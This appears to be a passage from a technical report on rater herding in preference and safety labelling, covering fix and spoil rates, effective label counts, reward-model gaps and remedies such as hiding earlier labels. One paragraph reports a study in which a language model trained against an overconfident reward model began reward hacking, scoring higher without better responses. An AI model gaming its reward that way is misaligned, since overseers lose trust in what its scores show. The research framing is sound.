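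| Settle a dispute between two raters | The arbitrator favours whoever labelled first | How often the first rater wins, and how many errors never become disputes |

No published study appears to have given all four instructions to the same raters, so the evidence on each comes from a different task.

### Judging for yourself with the label in view

The largest comparison comes from breast screening in England, where two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second, and others leave it visible. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two arrangements using records of 1.1 million women at 43 centres.

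For women attending their first screening, the second reader recalled an estimated 69.8% of those the first reader had recalled if the first decision was hidden, and 74.7% if it was visible. The second reader recalled an estimated 2.3% of those the first had not recalled, whether or not the decision was visible. Subtracting gives a C(1) of about 0.67 with the decision hidden and 0.72 with it visible. The excess from showing the decision is about 0.05, so nearly all of the correlation comes from differences between the mammograms.

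Seeing the first reader's decision made a difference only when that decision was a recall, which the average doesn't show. Out of every 100 women recalled by the first reader, a blind second reader would have cleared about 30, and seeing the recall led the second reader to recall about five of those 30 instead. A recall may prompt the second reader to look again for something they missed, and missing a cancer is worse than ordering an unnecessary test. If safety raters think the same way, a mistaken "unsafe" will spread more easily than a mistaken "safe", the opposite of what the votes on the social news site suggested. An audit of safety grades should therefore report P₁ and P₀ as well as the difference between them.

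Cooper and colleagues did not randomise which centres hid the first reader's decision from the second, and the centres differed in other ways. First readers, who had no earlier decision to see, also recalled slightly fewer women at centres where the second reader worked blind (5.09% against 5.35%). But a general difference in caution between centres would probably also have changed second readers' decisions about women the first reader had cleared, and those decisions were the same.

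### Checking a label and changing it only if it is wrong

Suppose first labels are 85% right, and a reviewer fixes 60% of the wrong ones and spoils 3% of the right ones. With right labels coded as 1,

C(1) = 0.97 − 0.60 = 0.37

accuracy after review = 0.85 × 0.97 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.91

If the items are equally hard, a blind second rater who is also right 85% of the time has a C(1) of 0. Someone who judged the two arrangements by C(1) alone would choose the blind rater's labels, even though they are less accurate.

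The reviewer can achieve this without being more skilled than the blind rater. Suppose one person is sure and right on 60% of items, sure and wrong on 3%, and unsure on the other 37%. Working blind, they guess when unsure and are right on 68% of those guesses, which brings them to 85% overall. As a reviewer, they change a label only when they are sure. Otherwise they keep the existing label, which is right 85% of the time and so more reliable than their guess. C(1) is then 37%, the share of items on which they defer.

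Two numbers describe review work better than C(1) does. The fix rate, f, is the share of wrong labels that the reviewer corrects, and the spoil rate, s, is the share of right labels that the reviewer makes wrong. They determine the correlation:

C(1) = (1 − s) − f = 1 − f − s

Very different reviewers can therefore have the same C(1). A reviewer who fixes 33% of wrong labels and makes 30% of correct labels wrong also has a C(1) of 0.37, but only 64% of the labels are correct after the review.

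Each rate needs a blind comparison, because wrong labels tend to be on hard items. If raters are right 95% of the time on half the items and 75% on the rest, a blind second rater is right 85% of the time overall but on only 78% of the items that the first rater got wrong. A reviewer who fixes 78% of errors on these items is doing as well as someone who never saw the labels. The auditor should give the same items to blind raters and calculate how often they are right where the first label was wrong (f_blind) and wrong where it was right (s_blind). The excess correlation then splits into two parts:

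excess correlation = (f_blind − f_seen) + (s_blind − s_seen)

The first part counts errors that survive because the reviewer saw the label, and the second counts right labels that survive for the same reason. In the example with equally hard items, the parts are 0.25 (0.85 − 0.60) and 0.12 (0.15 − 0.03). The harmful part is twice as large, but right labels are far more common than wrong ones. If a is the share of first labels that are right,

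gain in accuracy = a × (s_blind − s_seen) − (1 − a) × (f_blind − f_seen)

The gain is 0.85 × 0.12 − 0.15 × 0.25, or about 6 points. It would shrink if reviewers became more deferential or the first labels got worse.

These calculations require items with known answers, and estimating the fix rate requires many of them. If 85% of the first labels on 1,000 items are right, only 150 items have an error to fix, so the 95% interval for a fix rate of 60% runs from about 52% to 68%. For preferences with no right answer, a separate blind panel's choice can be used instead. The two rates then measure how often a review moves a label towards the panel's choice and how often it moves a label away from it.

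When errors are rare, rates alone can mislead. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms that two readers assessed without seeing each other's decisions. The second reader recalled 612 women whom the first had cleared. Those recalls led to 82 more cancer diagnoses, and the other 530 were false alarms. The false alarms were only about half a percent of the women the first reader had cleared, but there were more than six for each extra cancer. A team checking for rare safety violations should likewise report both the number of extra violations found and the number of false alarms.

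#### Reviewing compared with starting from scratch

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested the checking instruction on grammar. Five trained students worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English, marking each word's part of speech and its grammatical link to another word. For each sentence, one student labelled it from scratch and a second reviewed those labels. Two others each reviewed the output of a different parser, a program that analyses grammar. The researchers assigned these roles at random and didn't tell reviewers where the labels came from.

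Reviewers changed 11% of the first parser's links and 12% of the second's. About 18% of each parser's links were wrong, judged by the version people made from scratch. Some links the reviewers left alone were defensible, but the fifth student, who compared the versions without knowing their sources, preferred the human version in 57% to 64% of disagreements, depending on the parser and the kind of label. So reviewers had missed errors, even though all five students had labelled and reviewed hundreds of sentences before.

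The form made reviewers act on every word by entering a correction or deleting a mark to approve the label. GovTech Singapore's forced choice of label uses a similar idea. Reviewers still leaned towards the labels they saw. The mark may have reduced this effect, but Berzak and colleagues had no version without it for comparison.

The experiment also shows that a design with two separate chains can underestimate the influence of earlier labels. Each parser's links matched the reviewed version of its own output about 3.9 percentage points better than they matched the reviewed version of the other parser's output, which is the kind of difference that comparing two chains measures. But each parser also matched the other parser's reviewed version 2.5 points better than it matched the human version, because the parsers made some of the same mistakes and both sets of reviewers accepted them. Comparing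 the two chains would have missed about two-fifths of the influence. The same could happen if both chains began with labels from similar AI judges, and only a blind arm would reveal it.

Separate chains of labelling and review are useful for showing that review improves labels. In a second experiment, two students each labelled 300 newspaper sentences from scratch, and a different reviewer checked each version. After review, agreement between the two versions on the links rose from 88.3% to 90.3%. Neither reviewer saw the other version, so copying between the versions can't explain the increase. Berzak and colleagues attribute the increase to the removal of errors.

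As a compromise, they suggest that people review labels only where several parsers agree and otherwise label from scratch. When both parsers had given the same answer, the reviewed labels were about as good as the human ones. When a reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser gave, the judge preferred the human label 74% to 85% of the time.

### Reaching agreement and settling disputes

If two raters have to agree, their final labels match on every item and C(1) is 1, so the useful data are the labels from before the discussion. In *Working in Pairs* (Ho and Yin, 2018), pairs of crowd workers first answered separately, then discussed the task freely and updated their answers. They did significantly better work than people working alone on tasks such as labelling images and transcribing audio. Discussion had little effect on how well the same people later did similar tasks alone,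 so the benefit probably came from exchanging information about each item.

Two raters who are each right 85% of the time, with unrelated errors, are both right on 72% of items, both wrong on 2% and in disagreement on the remaining 25.5%. If w is the share of disagreements that they settle correctly,

accuracy after discussion = 0.7225 + 0.255 × w

With w at 0.5, accuracy is still 85%, so the discussion produces agreement without improving the labels. That would happen if the more forceful person always won and forcefulness were unrelated to being right. With w at 0.8, accuracy rises to 93%. An auditor should therefore record whose label won and whether it was right. The auditor should also record who spoke first. Stelmakh and colleagues note that some chairs of peer-review discussions invite the reviewer with the most extreme opinion to begin, while others invite the most positive or most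 negative reviewer.

Disagreements can also be sent to an arbitrator. If the arbitrator is a third blind rater of the same skill, the final labels are 94% right and each item needs 2.26 labels on average. The reviewer in the earlier example reached 91% with two labels per item. The reviewer's result is lower mostly because the reviewer approves 40% of wrong first labels, which leaves undisputed errors in 6% of all items, compared with 2% for two blind raters. These figures assume that items are equally hard. If some items misled nearly everyone, blind raters would share more errors.

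Breast screening has the same problem. Cooper and colleagues found that when the first reader recalled a woman, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time if that decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. At centres that arbitrate only disagreements, arbitrators would see 56 fewer cases for every 1,000 recalled by first readers. A fall in disagreements can therefore mean that raters have become more deferential, even if the quality team sees it as progress.

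An auditor can test an arbitrator for favouritism without extra labels by randomly assigning two blind raters to the first and second slots. An arbitrator who judges on the merits should then side with the first rater half the time. If the first rater wins 60% of disputes and A and B come first equally often, C(2) among the disputed items is 0.20 (0.60 − 0.40). The auditor should check separately whether the arbitrator favours senior raters, who may win more often because they are right more often.

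### What the screen shows

Suppose the items are alike, and raters copy the label on their screen 30% of the time and otherwise judge alone. If the screen always shows the first label, C(t) is 0.30 for every later rater. If it shows only the latest label, C(t) is 0.30, 0.09 and 0.03 for the second, third and fourth raters. Raters copy equally often in both cases, but an auditor who tracked only the first label would conclude that the second interface had almost eliminated the influence of earlier labels by the fourth rater. The auditor should also measure how closely each label follows the one its rater saw.

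In the earlier version of the Hokkaido quiz, Mori and colleagues found that students who didn't know the answer followed the majority more strongly as they saw more earlier answers. The 104 students answered each question alone, then again after each step as they were shown the latest one, five, eleven and 21 answers, and finally all earlier answers. When students saw five answers, 6 of the 240 chains ended at least 95% right and 4 ended less than 15% right. When they saw all the answers, those counts rose to 37 and 20.

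In the later version, students went straight from no information to the full totals, and the numbers were 69 and 38. Mori and colleagues conclude that people copy "more prudently" when information arrives gradually. This is plausible, but the two versions were separate experiments with different students, who earned one yen per right answer in the earlier version and two in the later one. Answering the same question up to six times may also have made students reluctant to change their minds. The caution didn't prevent wrong majorities, which occurred in about 15% of the analysed chains in both versions.

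**Totals or individual choices.** The Japanese urn experiment showed totals and the Californian one showed each guess, which is only one possible reason their results differed. A list of guesses can also give the first one extra weight. In *Information choice in a social learning experiment* (Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues, 2019), people guessed which of two urns the computer had picked. When the third person in a group saw that the first two had guessed differently, they sided with the first 62% of the time. A total of one to one would not have shown them which guess came first.

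Some interfaces reveal earlier labels only on request. In the main part of the experiment by Duffy and colleagues, 128 people took turns guessing in groups of four. Everyone after the first had to choose between drawing a ball, which indicated the correct answer two times in three, and seeing the earlier guesses. Among people in third position, 59% chose to see the guesses, compared with 84% in fourth.

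Drawing a ball would have paid better in both positions. Two earlier guesses are no better than one, because one is redundant if they agree and they cancel out if they differ. Given the mistakes people made, following the guesses was right about 64% of the time in third position and 66.2% in fourth, against 66.7% for a ball. The gap in fourth position is so small that choosing the guesses there is weak evidence of a bias, but the result in third position is more convincing. Duffy and colleagues think people overlooked the possibility that earlier guesses were tied, copied or mistaken.

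People in second position drew a ball 83% of the time when two more people would follow them, but 72% when they were last. They may have wanted to leave useful information for the others, or the larger group may have made them think differently. Telling raters that colleagues will rely on their label might encourage them to read the responses first, though nobody appears to have tested this on preference labels.

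**Who gave the label.** In Scotland, the second reader of a mammogram sees the first reader's opinion and identity only if they choose to. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) studied 83,265 examinations by 11 readers in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than themselves, and less often with those who were less experienced.

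If both readers worked blind on similar cases, a given pair should agree equally often whoever went first. An auditor who can't hide labels therefore has an easy way to test for influence, which is to compare the same two people in both orders. Of the ten readers with enough data, four had a significantly different level of agreement with the same partners depending on whether they read first or second. The records didn't include whether a second reader had looked at the first opinion, so de Vries and colleagues couldn't tell whether a few people always looked or many people sometimes did. The 81 pairs also overlapped, because they came from only 11 readers, so they are weaker evidence than 81 separate pairs would be.

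Knowing that a label came from an AI may matter less. Schroeder and colleagues showed some annotators "Suggested tags" and others "Suggested tags from AI". The share of tags that a majority chose varied little between the formats, and annotators found the suggestions about equally helpful either way.

A written reason can help the next rater notice an error they would have missed, or persuade them of something false. To separate these effects, an auditor could show some raters only the label, others the label with its reason, and others only the passage the reason cites. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, quoted evidence without a verdict didn't make people rely too much on the AI. If the auditor also asks for a label before revealing the reason, they keep a blind label and can calculate each rater's fix and spoil rates from the changes. As with the quiz, though, people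 may defend an answer they have already given.

### Making two audits comparable

The mixture of items affects the excess correlation even when raters behave identically. The excess was 0.05 for the mammograms and 0.20 in the invented audit, a fourfold difference. But differences between items explained 0.67 of the correlation for the mammograms and only 0.32 in the audit, which left less room for an excess in the mammogram data. Dividing each excess by the share that items don't explain gives 0.15 and 0.29, a roughly twofold difference. An audit report should therefore give the correlation in both arms as well as the difference between them.

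An auditor can compare two instructions or displays the same way as two pay schemes, by randomly assigning each rater to one version and keeping the items, pay and pool of raters the same. Switching a rater between instructions is risky, because someone who has spent a week checking labels may keep checking them when told to judge alone. Each version needs its own blind arm, because an instruction can also change how raters judge when they see no label.

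For audits at different times or companies, the logs of what each rater saw and when are not enough. The records should also include:

- the exact instruction, and what happened when raters disagreed;
- any job title or level of experience shown beside a label;
- whether the form had an answer already filled in, and how much extra work a change required;
- the accuracy of the first labels on items with known answers, because a reviewer who defers to labels that are 95% right does less harm than one who defers to labels that are 70% right;
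- the source of every suggestion, including which earlier labels trained any model that produced it.

The last item matters because raters can influence one another through a model without seeing each other's labels. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), 21 students labelled tweets in two rounds. One group worked without suggestions, another got suggestions from a model trained only on expert labels, and a third got suggestions that the researchers updated for the second round. If such updates draw on the raters' labels, an early mistake can return as a suggestion on a different item. C(t) compares labels on the same item, so it would not detect this. In this study, 30 of the 100 tweets in each round already had expert labels, so the researchers could compare the groups against a common standard.

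## What dependent labels do to training, and what to do about them

Five labels on one item can be worth five opinions or barely more than one, depending on how much the raters copied. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard survey formula to discount clusters of raters, and the same formula works for labels on a single item. If n raters label it and r is the correlation between any two of their labels given the item, then

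effective number of labels = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With five labels and an r of 0.3, the effective number of labels is 5/2.2, or about 2.3. A developer would pay for five labels and get the precision of about 2.3 independent ones. Lengthening the chain helps little, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r.

| Correlation r | 3 labels | 5 labels | 10 labels | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
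| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |

The raw C(t) is the wrong value for r because it includes differences between items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) took a language task with 100 human answers per item and drew ten at random for each item. Answers drawn this way are independent given the item. But applying the formula to the raw correlation between their errors gave an effective count of only 4.0 to 5.8 answers, because people tend to get the same hard items wrong.

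An auditor should therefore use the rescaled excess correlation, which was 0.29 in the invented audit. If later raters each copied one random earlier label 29% of the time, labels further apart in the sequence would be less alike, and five labels would carry about as much information as 3.1 independent ones.

### A chain compared with a blind panel

If each rater's private impression is right two times in three, a long chain of raters in the simple cascade model is right 80% of the time. The majority of five blind raters is right 79% of the time, so a chain of 50 raters does about as well as a panel of five. The majority of 51 blind raters would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

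A chain of raters who see earlier labels does more harm when someone treats its labels as independent. Suppose nine of ten labels favour A. If the raters had judged alone, each label for A would double the odds that A is better, and each label for B would halve them. Eight more labels for A than for B would make the odds 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6%.

In the simple cascade model, a nine-to-one split for A can occur only if the first two raters disagree, the next two both choose A, and everyone after that copies them. The first two labels cancel out, leaving two impressions in favour of A, which give it odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. A unanimous chain of ten is no stronger evidence, since it also rests on two impressions.

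AI judges can give misleading unanimous verdicts even when they don't see each other's answers. Kohli's nine judges, from seven families of models, counted as about 2.2 independent votes on the main dataset. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. This is closer to the problem of raters who share a trainer than to herding, so hiding labels wouldn't help.

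### Why agreement rises as independence falls

If second raters copy the first label a fraction k of the time and otherwise judge alone,

agreement = blind agreement + k × (1 − blind agreement)

More copying always means more agreement, up to 100% when everyone copies, while the labels themselves get no more accurate.

Copying also makes unanimous labels less trustworthy. If 70% of raters would choose A on an item, three blind raters are unanimous 37% of the time, and 7% of those unanimous verdicts are for B. If each later rater instead copies a random earlier label 30% of the time, they are unanimous 51% of the time, and 15% of the unanimous verdicts are for B. A developer who keeps only unanimous items would get more data from the copying raters, but with about twice the proportion of verdicts for the less popular response.

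Filtering by agreement is more defensible when the judges work separately. *OSReward* (2026), which covers reward models for AI agents that operate computers, reports that voting among AI judges doesn't improve their verdicts because the judges "herd". For training data, it kept only the agent runs on which diverse, strong judges had independently reached the same verdict. Kohli's figures offer some support for this, since the panel's majority was right on 91% of unanimous items and 63% of the others. The filter raises accuracy, but it leaves in the errors that the judges share and discards the contested cases.

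An increase in agreement can have both good and bad causes. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025) had 18 people mark events in surveillance-style videos and showed them AI-suggested segments for half of each person's videos. Agreement between pairs of annotators was 0.67 with suggestions and 0.62 without, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Annotators' agreement with the group consensus hardly changed (0.64 with suggestions and 0.63 without), but the consensus included each person's own answer, which would tend to hide a difference.

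Much of the extra agreement was about when events started and stopped. The variety of event labels stayed almost the same, and annotators relabelled half of the suggested segments, so the suggestions may mostly have removed trivial differences in timing. But Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge that their study, with 30 videos, was too small to rule out a subtler influence on the labels.

### What the reward model learns

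The Bradley–Terry formula turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. Solved the other way round, it gives the reward gap that a given preference implies:

reward gap = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A reward model that fitted the labels on a pair exactly would learn a reward gap of 0.85 from a 70% preference and 2.20 from a 90% preference. In practice, a reward model has to fit many pairs at once, so it only approximates these gaps.

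The gap matters because the next stage of training amplifies it. In the idealised case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through, increasing the gap by Δ multiplies the AI system's odds of giving one response rather than the other by e^(Δ/β), where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the system close to its starting point. Increasing the gap from 0.85 to 2.20 multiplies the odds by 3.9 if β is 1, and by 15 if β is 0.5.

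Whether herding changes the gap depends on how raters copy.

**Copying in proportion.** Knyazev and Oosterhuis (2022), in *The Bandwagon Effect*, analyse ratings on websites where each user partly follows the average so far:

P(next rating is positive) = w × p + (1 − w) × average so far

Here p is the item share, and w is the weight on the user's own view. Knyazev and Oosterhuis prove that the expected value of every rating, and of the average, is still p. Early ratings that are high or low by chance pull later ones in the same direction, but the upward and downward pulls cancel out on average.

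Dependent labels make the average converge on p more slowly, or not at all. In simulations with a p of 40%, the average came reliably within 5 points of p after fewer than 300 blind ratings. This took more than 1,000 ratings when w fell gradually from 1 to 0.6, and more than a million when w fell to 0.1. If w keeps shrinking towards zero fast enough, for example as 1/n for the nth user, the average never settles on p.

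This need not do much harm to a reward model. The training loss that Lambert describes is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Averaged over the labels on one pair, this loss is linear in the share of labels favouring A. Errors in that share therefore tend to cancel out across many similar pairs, and the model learns roughly the same gap as it would from blind labels, only less precisely. The errors don't cancel if the model memorises individual pairs, but Lambert notes that developers usually train reward models on the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

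It also fails if the developer reduces each item to its majority label, because the chance that the majority prefers A is not a linear function of the share of raters who prefer A. On items where 70% of raters prefer A, the majority of five blind labels is A 84% of the time, which implies a gap of 1.64 instead of 0.85. If raters copy a random earlier label 30% of the time, these figures fall to 78% and 1.24, so the gap is less exaggerated, but only because the majority is wrong more often.

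**Following the majority.** When raters side with the majority more often than its share of earlier labels, the average preference changes. In the earlier example, where 20% of raters always sided with the majority, a 70% preference became 76%, which raises the implied gap from 0.85 to 1.15. Reaching 90% would require two-thirds of raters to follow the majority, and a chain with that many followers could settle at either 90% or 23% for A, depending on its early labels. At 90% the implied gap is 2.20, and at 23% it is −1.19, which is a preference for the worse response.

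A reward model trained on many similar pairs will learn a gap somewhere in between. If four chains in five ended on the better side, the pooled share would be 77% and the gap about 1.2. On average, herding would exaggerate the preference much less than it does in a typical chain. The model risks learning the full gap of 2.20 mainly when it memorises, or when few chains end on the worse side.

### What experiments show about over-confident labels

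No published study appears to have trained one reward model on labels from raters who saw earlier labels and another on blind labels for the same items, so how much herding affects reward models is unmeasured. The closest evidence concerns majority labels, which are over-confident for a different reason.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained reward models on four datasets in which annotators often disagreed. They trained one version on the share of annotators who preferred each response and another on only the majority choice. The majority version produced larger reward gaps, and its predicted probabilities were usually less accurate. For one dataset, their average squared error on a separate benchmark was 0.295, compared with 0.236 for the version trained on shares. The majority version was more accurate at picking the preferred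 response in some comparisons and less accurate in others.

Fang and colleagues then used the reward models to train a small language model and judged the results with a stronger reward model. When they only picked the best of several responses, the two versions did about equally well. Under reinforcement learning, the language model trained with the majority version soon began reward hacking, meaning that it earned higher scores without giving better responses. This fits the concern about exaggerated gaps. However, a third type of reward model, which learned from the vote shares and also estimated its own uncertainty, failed in the same way, so overconfident labels can't be the only cause.

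A reward model can also be over-confident for reasons unrelated to how raters worked. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that standard reward models strongly favour one response even on pairs that divided the annotators. An auditor therefore can't infer herding from large gaps between a reward model's scores, and has to look at the labels.

### Remedies, from cheapest to most expensive

The easiest remedy is to hide earlier labels until the rater has submitted. This requires only a software change, and it removes the labels' influence even if the developer doesn't know how raters copy. The software should also hide running totals and AI suggestions, and avoid indirect clues, such as a queue that raters know contains only disputed items. If raters can revise their label after seeing the others, only the first version counts as a separate opinion.

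That doesn't help with data the developer already has. If the logs show who labeled each item first and that they saw no other labels, the developer can keep only those first labels. Five labels with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to only 2.3 independent ones, so dropping four of them loses 1.3 effective labels per item. This is worthwhile if raters followed majorities, because it removes a distortion that more data would not. If they copied earlier labels in proportion to their frequency, the later labels add less information but don't distort the result, so it's better to keep them.

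For new data, collecting one label each on more items may be better anyway. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using 50,000 labels to train an AI judge to predict how opinion divides. The judge trained on one label for each of 50,000 items had an average squared error of 0.076, compared with 0.097 for the judge trained on ten labels for each of 5,000 items. The comparison isn't clean, because the two judges were also trained by different methods, and an AI model playing various personas supplied the labels.

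Relabelling a sample blind requires one new label per item. If the sample is random, it can also serve as the blind arm of an audit. A developer who mainly wants to repair the data can instead choose the items most likely to do harm. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* estimates how much each training label worsens a reward model's performance on a small trusted set. When people reviewed 100 labels the method flagged in Anthropic's public data, they judged 47 to be wrong. A sample chosen this way can't be used to estimate how common herding is, because it deliberately over-represents bad labels.

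Giving chains less weight takes almost no computing, but the developer first needs an audit to find r. With five labels and an r of 0.3, each label would get a weight of 0.45, so the item would count as 2.3 labels in training instead of five. This stops long chains from dominating items with fewer but independent labels. It doesn't correct the labels, because those that converged on the wrong response still favour it at any weight. Kohli tested more sophisticated weighting on AI judges, including weights based on the right answers. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

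The most ambitious remedy is to model the copying and subtract it. In the formula from Knyazev and Oosterhuis, each rating can be corrected to

(rating − (1 − w) × average so far) / w

Suppose w is 0.7 and the first label was A, coded as 1. A second label of A stays at 1, while a second label of B becomes −0.43. A negative share makes no sense for a single rater, but the corrected labels average to p over many items.

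The correction worked poorly in their simulations. With weak copying, neither this method nor a more elaborate one clearly beat the plain average. With strong copying, both eventually did better, but between about 10 and 1,000 ratings the simple correction was less reliable than no correction. Both methods also lost most of their advantage when w had to be estimated, even though the estimate came from 20 separate groups that each gave 100 ratings. Knyazev and Oosterhuis conclude that correcting for the effect remains an open problem. For chains of three to five labels, hiding the earlier ones is cheaper and more reliable.

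### When visible labels are worth keeping

The usual argument for showing earlier labels is that it saves time, but the evidence is mixed. In the video experiment, annotators took 23% less time with suggestions because they could adjust a segment instead of drawing one. When Schroeder and colleagues suggested themes for quotations, annotators took longer, averaging 66 to 91 seconds per quotation in the main dataset, compared with 54 without suggestions. An extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain some of the added time. The annotators with suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers, so raters' own impressions are a poor guide to whether a display helps. Raters choosing between two responses have nothing to draw and spend their time reading, so a visible label would save time mainly by letting them read less.

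Visible labels are more useful for correcting plain errors, such as a misclick or a missed factual mistake. In the earlier example, review reached 91% accuracy with two labels per item, while two blind raters and an arbitrator reached 94% with 2.26. If reviewing a label took 23% less time than labelling from scratch, labelling and reviewing an item would take as long as producing 1.77 labels, about a fifth less than the blind arrangement. A developer might reasonably accept the lower accuracy to save that time.

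Review is the better choice when the item has a right answer, first labels are mostly right, and the developer wants one final label rather than a measure of how opinion divides. Many safety grades under detailed rules meet these conditions, but most judgements about which response is more helpful don't. Even when review is the better choice, the reviewed label should enter the training data once, not as agreement between two raters.

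New raters can learn just as well from experienced colleagues' labels if they see them after submitting their own. Labelling first also shows the trainer where each newcomer goes wrong. How much newcomers learn from seeing the labels is uncertain, since the crowd workers who discussed tasks in pairs did little better when they later worked alone.

### Retesting after a change

Agreement will probably fall when a developer starts hiding earlier labels from raters. In the invented audit, it would drop from 76% to 66%, and a manager who hadn't been warned might blame careless work and show the labels again. Comparing agreement before and after the change can't establish why it fell, because the items and raters may also have changed.

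It is better to keep the old display for a random part of the work and run three arms over the same weeks. One arm uses the old display and another uses the new one. In the third, the second label comes from a rater on the same teams who has no access to discussion channels. If the new display works, its C(1) should match that of the third arm. A higher C(1) would suggest that raters still learn of each other's labels in some other way, such as through chat. The developer should make the arms as large as those in the first audit and keep pay and instructions the same throughout.

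Independence should also be retested after later redesigns of the interface, even those that don't change how labels are shown. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) argues that human feedback reflects the interface used to collect it as well as the raters' preferences.

The developer should also test the reward model separately. One way is to train two copies on the same items, one with labels from the old display and one with blind labels, and compare them on new items that several blind raters have labelled. Among pairs where a model gives one response a 90% chance of being preferred, about 90% of the blind labels should favour that response. If herding had exaggerated the preferences, the share would be lower for the copy trained on labels from the old display.

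The test items need blind labels too, or the comparison will favour whichever model has learned to predict labels influenced by earlier ones. Schroeder and colleagues observed a version of this problem when they graded AI models against human annotators' labels. The models scored significantly higher against labels from people who had seen the models' suggestions than against labels from people who hadn't.
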